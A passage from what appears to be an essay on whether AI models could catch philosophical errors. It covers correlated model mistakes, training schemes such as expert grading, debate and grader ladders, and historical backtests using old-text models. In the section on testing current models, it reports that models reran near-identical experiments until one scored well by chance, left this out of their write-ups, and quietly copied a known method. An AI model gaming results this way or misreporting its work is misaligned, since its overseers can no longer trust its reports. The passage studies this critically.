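The problem remains when no user is involved. The researchers also had two copies of the same model talk for 60 messages with no set task. Afterwards, several of the models were more inclined to say that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious. Four of the seven models drifted into meditative or symbolic language. These conversations changed the models' answers, often in the same direction, without any new observations, though a debate with a definite question might go better. If philosophers had such models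 check one another's work, they could mistake a shared drift for independent agreement.

### Do different laboratories supply enough variety?

Using models from several companies is the obvious alternative to using copies of one. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

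Real models are somewhere in between, and in some subjects they are close to the bad case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when several models get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

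The legal results are less discouraging for philosophy than they look, because philosophers can examine the reasons behind a minority answer, which are lost in a vote. Berlin didn't need a majority to show that Ayer's first definition failed. But somebody has to recognise the good minority argument, and philosophy has no answer key to check it against.

Laboratories train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, which may explain some of the similarity between them. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one example of each of 95 kinds of thing. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them. In three model families with public versions from different stages of training, the biggest shift towards the common answers came when developers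 trained the model on example replies.

When models avoided the most common answer, they mostly chose the same alternative. Asked for a condiment, for example, models that didn't answer "ketchup" answered "mustard" 91% of the time. Naming a condiment is very different from defending a theory of perception, but if the pattern carried over to philosophy, models that gave up a popular theory might all move to the same rival, leaving the other theories without defenders.

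Combining models from different laboratories can make a group's ideas more diverse. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares groups of agents running on one model with groups that combined models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Where some agents had authority over others, mixing models made the group's ideas 34% more diverse in one arrangement and 15% more diverse in another. Where all the agents were equals, diversity fell by 4%. How a group is organised can evidently matter as much as which models are in it. More diverse ideas are not necessarily better, however. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, reports that very large differences in agents' values can make a group unstable.

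The contrast between Claude and Grok on Philosophy Bench shows that companies can produce models with different moral habits. Some of the difference reflects company policy, since Anthropic asks Claude, in its published principles, to meet unusually high standards of honesty. In Zollman's model it doesn't matter why D is more hopeful than the others, as long as D keeps testing and responds to the results. Differences in what companies prefer could therefore produce useful variety by accident. This is less likely on questions where every company wants the same answer, or where none has thought about it.

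Models from several laboratories would probably catch some mistakes that copies of one model would miss. They would be much less reliable at catching mistakes that come from training on the same text or with the same methods, and a widely accepted philosophical error could easily be one of these. Human philosophers would still be useful critics here, even if the models were better at most arguments.

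New models may not bring new opinions the way newcomers to a field sometimes do. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist over successive releases, although the latest generation of Claude models became less so. The members of a human field also change gradually, whereas a company can replace every copy of a model on the same day. If only that model defended a minority view, the view could lose all its AI defenders without anyone arguing against it.

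## How could the ability to correct philosophical errors be trained and tested?

A group of critics with different views can catch a mistake only if some of them recognise a good objection. Researchers have proposed several ways to train models to recognise good objections. We can see how each might go wrong by imagining that developers had tried it while vitalism, positivism or the sense-datum theory was still popular, with the experts of the time as teachers.

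### Rewarding agreement with experts

The simplest proposal is to train models on expert ratings of how badly an objection damages an argument, like those Cooper and colleagues collected. A developer shows the model an argument and an objection, asks for a score, and rewards the model for coming close to the expert's score. The trained model can then grade objections that another model writes.

Training a model on experts' ratings of objections could work even if the experts are wrong about the conclusion. Ayer admitted that Berlin's objection defeated his first definition of meaningfulness, but remained a positivist. A model trained on Ayer's ratings would have learned to score that objection highly, and probably Church's proof too.

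Training on expert ratings would have worked less well where the experts' standards were wrong. Broad knew the objection that things can look different from how they are, but thought it explained too little, so a model trained on his ratings would have rated it poorly. Positivists would have given high ratings to the objection that a metaphysical argument is meaningless. Biologists in 1907 might have rated objections to Driesch's reasoning sensibly, but their ratings could not have shown anyone how embryos develop.

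A model rewarded for writing objections will also find worthless ones that the scorer accepts. Developers can check for this by giving the scorer objections they know to be worthless. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why such checks matter with an example from physics. Scientists often accept a simplified description of a complicated system if the description predicts its own future. A description that represents every state of the system as zero contains no information about it, but predicts its own future perfectly because zero always follows zero. This description passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A scorer that rewarded only consistency could likewise accept an empty philosophical theory.

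Rejecting worthless candidates is not enough either. The same paper examines a common method for deciding which concept a part of a language model responds to. The method rejected all 16 worthless candidates, but a separate experiment supported only 45% of the strongest candidates it accepted.

### The escalating ladder

Expert ratings become less useful once a model is better at philosophy than the experts. Bentham's Bulldog, who places current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students, suggests an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers would grade models, and developers would use the grades to improve them. Once the models were somewhat better than most philosophers, they would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that.

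The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. People can see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, was very good without being as good themselves. The history of positivism supports this, at least when the better work is only slightly beyond what they could produce. Ayer missed the fault in his first definition but saw it when Berlin pointed it out, and many people who could never have invented Church's proof can follow it.

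The graders are supposed to assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for conclusions like "the Earth is flat", which probably mean that something has gone wrong in the reasoning. This exception would be hard to do without, but it could protect a shared mistake. Moore thought it obvious that sense-data exist. If he had been the first to grade the models, he might have treated one that denied sense-data much as we would treat one that believed in a flat Earth, and the next generation of models would have learned to find sense-data obvious too.

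Small errors could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and no later generation repairs bad ones. After ten generations, the chance that the standards are still sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The figures are invented. Later models might well correct some errors, but if all the original graders share a mistake, the ladder starts with that mistake.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several different models as graders and trusting the answers they converge on. This would help more if the ladders began with graders who disagreed, such as Carnap and a metaphysician, since models from different companies already share many of their mistakes. The ladders might also never converge, because an ideal Kantian might be as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Bentham's Bulldog, the host, Fin Moorhouse,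 doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed how people might reject moral conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre.

A ladder would probably have found the faults in Ayer's definitions, which are easy to see once someone has pointed them out. It might only have produced more sophisticated versions of the sense-data theory, since Price's defence was already very competent. A ladder of readers and arguers could not have learned what Buchner learned about yeast without a laboratory.

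### Keeping the rules that work

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a way to choose AIs for philosophical work without grading their philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent AIs on different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, and another general principles. One might accept a slightly worse fit with the data to get a much simpler theory. Developers would test all the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers the questions whose answers can't be checked.

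Testing a system on its forecasts of experiments is attractive because the system gains no advantage from holding a popular philosophical opinion. The method suits vitalism well. A system that treated "I can't imagine a mechanism" as strong evidence would have forecast badly, because chemists kept finding mechanisms. Even a good forecaster might have been wrong for a while, since chemists' earlier failures with yeast made it reasonable to expect Buchner's experiment to fail too.

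Two sets of rules can agree on everything we can check and disagree about the rest. Suppose one system dismisses every question that observation and logic can't settle, while another answers such questions by choosing the simplest theory. If their rules are otherwise the same, they will make the same forecasts and prove the same theorems, so test scores can't distinguish them. The first system more or less follows logical positivism. Shulman's plan could therefore have left the positivists' central idea in place, though a system good at logic should have found the fault in Ayer's definition.

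The plan would have had similar trouble with sense-data. A system that tends to accept what seems obvious in experience might have agreed with Price, and one that avoids positing extra objects might have disagreed with him, but neither tendency would necessarily affect a system's forecasts.

Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but accepts that the rules that work best in checkable subjects may be wrong for philosophy, and that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Cooper and colleagues found that thinking modes gave little help with rating arguments, which is slightly discouraging, but they tested models from 2025, and Shulman has superintelligent systems in mind.

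### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training models to debate. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training reinforces the winning arguments. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Each debater can challenge a single step in the other's argument, and the dispute narrows until the judge can check what is left without having to follow the whole argument.

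Ayer's definition would suit this method. One debater claims that it excludes nonsense, and the other presents Church's compound sentence. The defender then has to say which step of the proof fails, and the judge has to check only that step. Software such as Pensatura could help with the check. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect such tools to also expose words that change meaning between premises.

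In other debates, the last disputed step might be the one that people already disagreed about. An argument over sense-data would probably narrow to whether you must be aware of something yellow whenever something looks yellow to you. Price found this obvious, so the defender of sense-data would win if Price were the judge. An argument over entelechy might narrow to whether Driesch had ruled out every possible mechanism. A fair judge would say, as Frank did in 1932, that he hadn't, but this would weaken the case for vitalism without showing that vitalism was false.

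The debaters may also fail to think of the best objection. In 2024, Noichl reported in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* that simulated debates between models were "extremely stereotypical" and mostly repeated commonplaces. Those were informal tests of models such as GPT-4o, with no special training in debate, so current models might do much better. But if neither copy can think of Church's sentence, the defender of Ayer's definition will win and training will reinforce the defence.

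### Models that have read only old text

So far this is guesswork about what trained models would have done. Researchers could replace some of it with a historical backtest, giving a model an old mistake that its training data doesn't mention. Ordinary commercial models are unsuitable because, as Broadstreet's *History LLMs* puts it, "they cannot forget". But several groups have trained models from scratch on old text.

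In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduce TypewriterLM and compare it with four other language models. They asked each model about hundreds of events from before its cutoff date. For the best version of each model, the table gives the share of answers with both the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. daily.dev lists the cutoffs for Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich that the comparison did not include. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

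| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | Not in the comparison |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% |

Only Ranke-4B has a version with training data that runs to 1946, when Ayer published his repaired definition. Its makers plan to release the models' training data, code and intermediate versions, but in May 2026 the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, history-llms, still listed no public collections.

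Researchers have mostly tested old-text models on language, general knowledge and whether descriptions of later events are harder for them to predict. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events and found that events after 1930 were harder for it to predict, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. They also showed old-text models a few examples of computer programs and asked for new ones. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie changed a plus to a minus, turning a program that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet into one that moved each letter back.

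Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they report no results. None of these tests requires a model to find a fault in a philosophical argument.

A cutoff of 1930 also doesn't make a model think like someone in 1930. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the model talkie has named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current American president. A model with a 1946 cutoff may likewise have been trained on far more Victorian prose than modern logic.

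### A backtest on Ayer's definition

To run the test, researchers would give a 1946 model Ayer's repaired definition and ask whether it does what he wanted, without hinting that it doesn't. They could add a short logic textbook from before 1946 to make up for the model's lack of reading in logic.

The model should get no credit for saying that the verification principle fails its own test, or for repeating Berlin's objection to the earlier definition, because critics had already made both points. It should get some credit for proving a smaller fault, such as the one Hempel noticed in 1950. If "the needle will move" passes Ayer's test, so does "the needle will move and the Absolute is lazy", because adding a claim to a sentence never removes any of its consequences. The model should get full credit only if it proves, by Church's method or another, that almost any sentence passes by itself.

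A program could check most of this. Church's proof uses three observation sentences and one arbitrary sentence. These have only 16 combinations of true and false, so a program can check them all to see whether one set of sentences implies another. Levine and colleagues counted a programming problem as solved if a model got it right at least once in 100 tries. Researchers could fairly use the same standard here, because the program would pick out a valid proof without anyone's philosophical help.

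They should also include definitions that don't have this fault. For example, a rule that only observation sentences are meaningful is much too strict, but it doesn't count any nonsense about the Absolute as meaningful. A model that offers a proof that it does has learned to object even when the fault isn't there.

If the model failed, it might just be too weak for the test. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computing but on web text, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* makes the twin available for comparisons. A similar twin for the 1946 model could be trained on text about Church. If it failed too, we would learn little from the old model's failure about whether philosophical judgement can be learned from old text. I expect the twin would fail if it were as weak as the models in the table.

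An easier version would show the model Church's proof alongside copies with one broken step, and measure which version it assigns the highest probability. Success would show less, because recognising a valid proof is much easier than finding one, but this version might suit models trained only on historical text better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the past. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored by the probability they assigned to the answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own.

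One definition is also too small a sample. Karl Popper's 1963 definition of what makes one theory closer to the truth than another offers a similar case. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on his definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Using this case as a test would require a model with a training cutoff between those dates, and copyright makes later text harder to use. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because the American public domain went no further.

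### Looking for leaks

Later text easily gets into collections of old text. Talkie has a 1930 cutoff but contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM, with a 1913 cutoff, contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a cataloguing problem: a journal volume can be recorded under the year the journal began. The same problem could ruin a test on Ayer's definition. Church's 1949 review appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which began in 1936, so a collection with a 1946 cutoff could include the review by mistake.

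Models can also pick up modern ideas when developers train them to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and a modern judge might favour doubts about positivism because its training data includes positivism's later decline. Luo and colleagues built their answers almost entirely from words in old source passages, but still used a modern model to write some of the questions. Testing a model before this stage, when it can only continue a text, would be safer. Testers could give it the opening of an imaginary review of Ayer's book to continue.

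Asking about later events is a useful check, but a crude one. On a looser standard that ignores the year, talkie answered 53.3% of Luo and colleagues' questions correctly for events before its cutoff and 0.9% for later ones. If it recalls leaked events as easily as others, then the share of later events that leaked is about

0.009 / 0.533 ≈ 1.7%.

The real share could be higher, because talkie was probably trained on less text about a leaked event than about an ordinary one. It could also be lower, if some answers were lucky guesses. An average over many events can't show whether a particular two-page review leaked.

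Researchers would therefore have to search the training text for Church's argument, including reworded versions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) warns that leaks of this kind are extremely hard to detect. Even a small leak can matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that adding one copy of a mathematics test to the training text of small models let them predict the test better than any amount of training on the clean text should have allowed.

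Another check is to disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a model that had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with changed ones, and guessing would give 50%. So a model that finds the fault only when it sees Ayer's name is probably remembering it. Even passing the disguised test doesn't rule out memory. The model in that study always recognised relativity, apparently from the form of an equation, and Church's formula also has a distinctive form.

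### Testing current models on new discoveries

Researchers can avoid old text by testing current models on a discovery too recent for them to have read about. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) did this for machine learning. They chose a new training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

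On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 barely mentioned this in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention it at all.

Before Owen and Bye finished, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the original paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a partial copy of the human method. Its output didn't mention the copying, but it had searched the provided code for the method's abbreviation. Even the models that could recall the method failed to match the original result, so coming up with the idea was not their only difficulty.

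Philosophers could run a similar test by collecting refutations of precise definitions as soon as they appear and giving the definitions to models that have already been released. These models would be far more capable than any trained only on old text, but each refutation would be useful only until companies trained new models on it. They would also need to read the models' working and count failed attempts, not just rely on the models' own reports. And they should check whether the models can follow each refutation when shown it, since a model that can't is unlikely to come up with it.

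### Why vitalism and sense-data need other tests

A model could not have worked out how embryos develop just by reasoning about Driesch's lectures, but it might have noticed that his list of possible mechanisms was incomplete. Researchers could test this with a model trained only on text up to 1913, which could include the lectures but not Frank's criticism. They would have to check whether the training text included any earlier critics.

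The other ability to test is learning from experiments. Researchers could tell a model what chemists knew in 1896 and ask how likely it is that yeast juice will ferment sugar with no living cells in it. They could then reveal Buchner's result and ask what a vitalist should give up. A good answer would give up the claim about fermentation, but not yet the claim about embryos. The test needs a model whose training data ends before 1897, and the only one in the table is TimeCapsuleLLM, which couldn't correctly recall a single event.

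One forecast would not be enough, because a sensible chemist could have got it wrong. The test should cover many experiments, including some that went against the mechanists, such as Driesch's on sea urchins. Otherwise a model could do well by always predicting that the mechanists were right.

In the sense-data debate, there is no proof to check or decisive experiment to forecast. A model trained only on text up to 1939 should get little credit for repeating Reid's point that a table can appear to change without changing. Philosophers at that time still lacked a developed answer to Broad's question about the tilted penny. Researchers could therefore ask the model for a theory that answers it, and then to compare how that theory and the sense-data theory explain hallucinations, the speckled hen and the waterfall illusion.

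Someone would then have to judge the result. Allowing 100 attempts would no longer be fair, because whoever picked the best one would be doing part of the philosophical work. Philosophers today might also favour a theory because it resembles one they already hold. The researchers could reduce this bias by including graders who believe in sense-data, such as Howard Robinson, and by mixing the model's answers with unlabelled human ones. Since Robinson may be right, a model that defended sense-data well should not lose marks for its conclusion.
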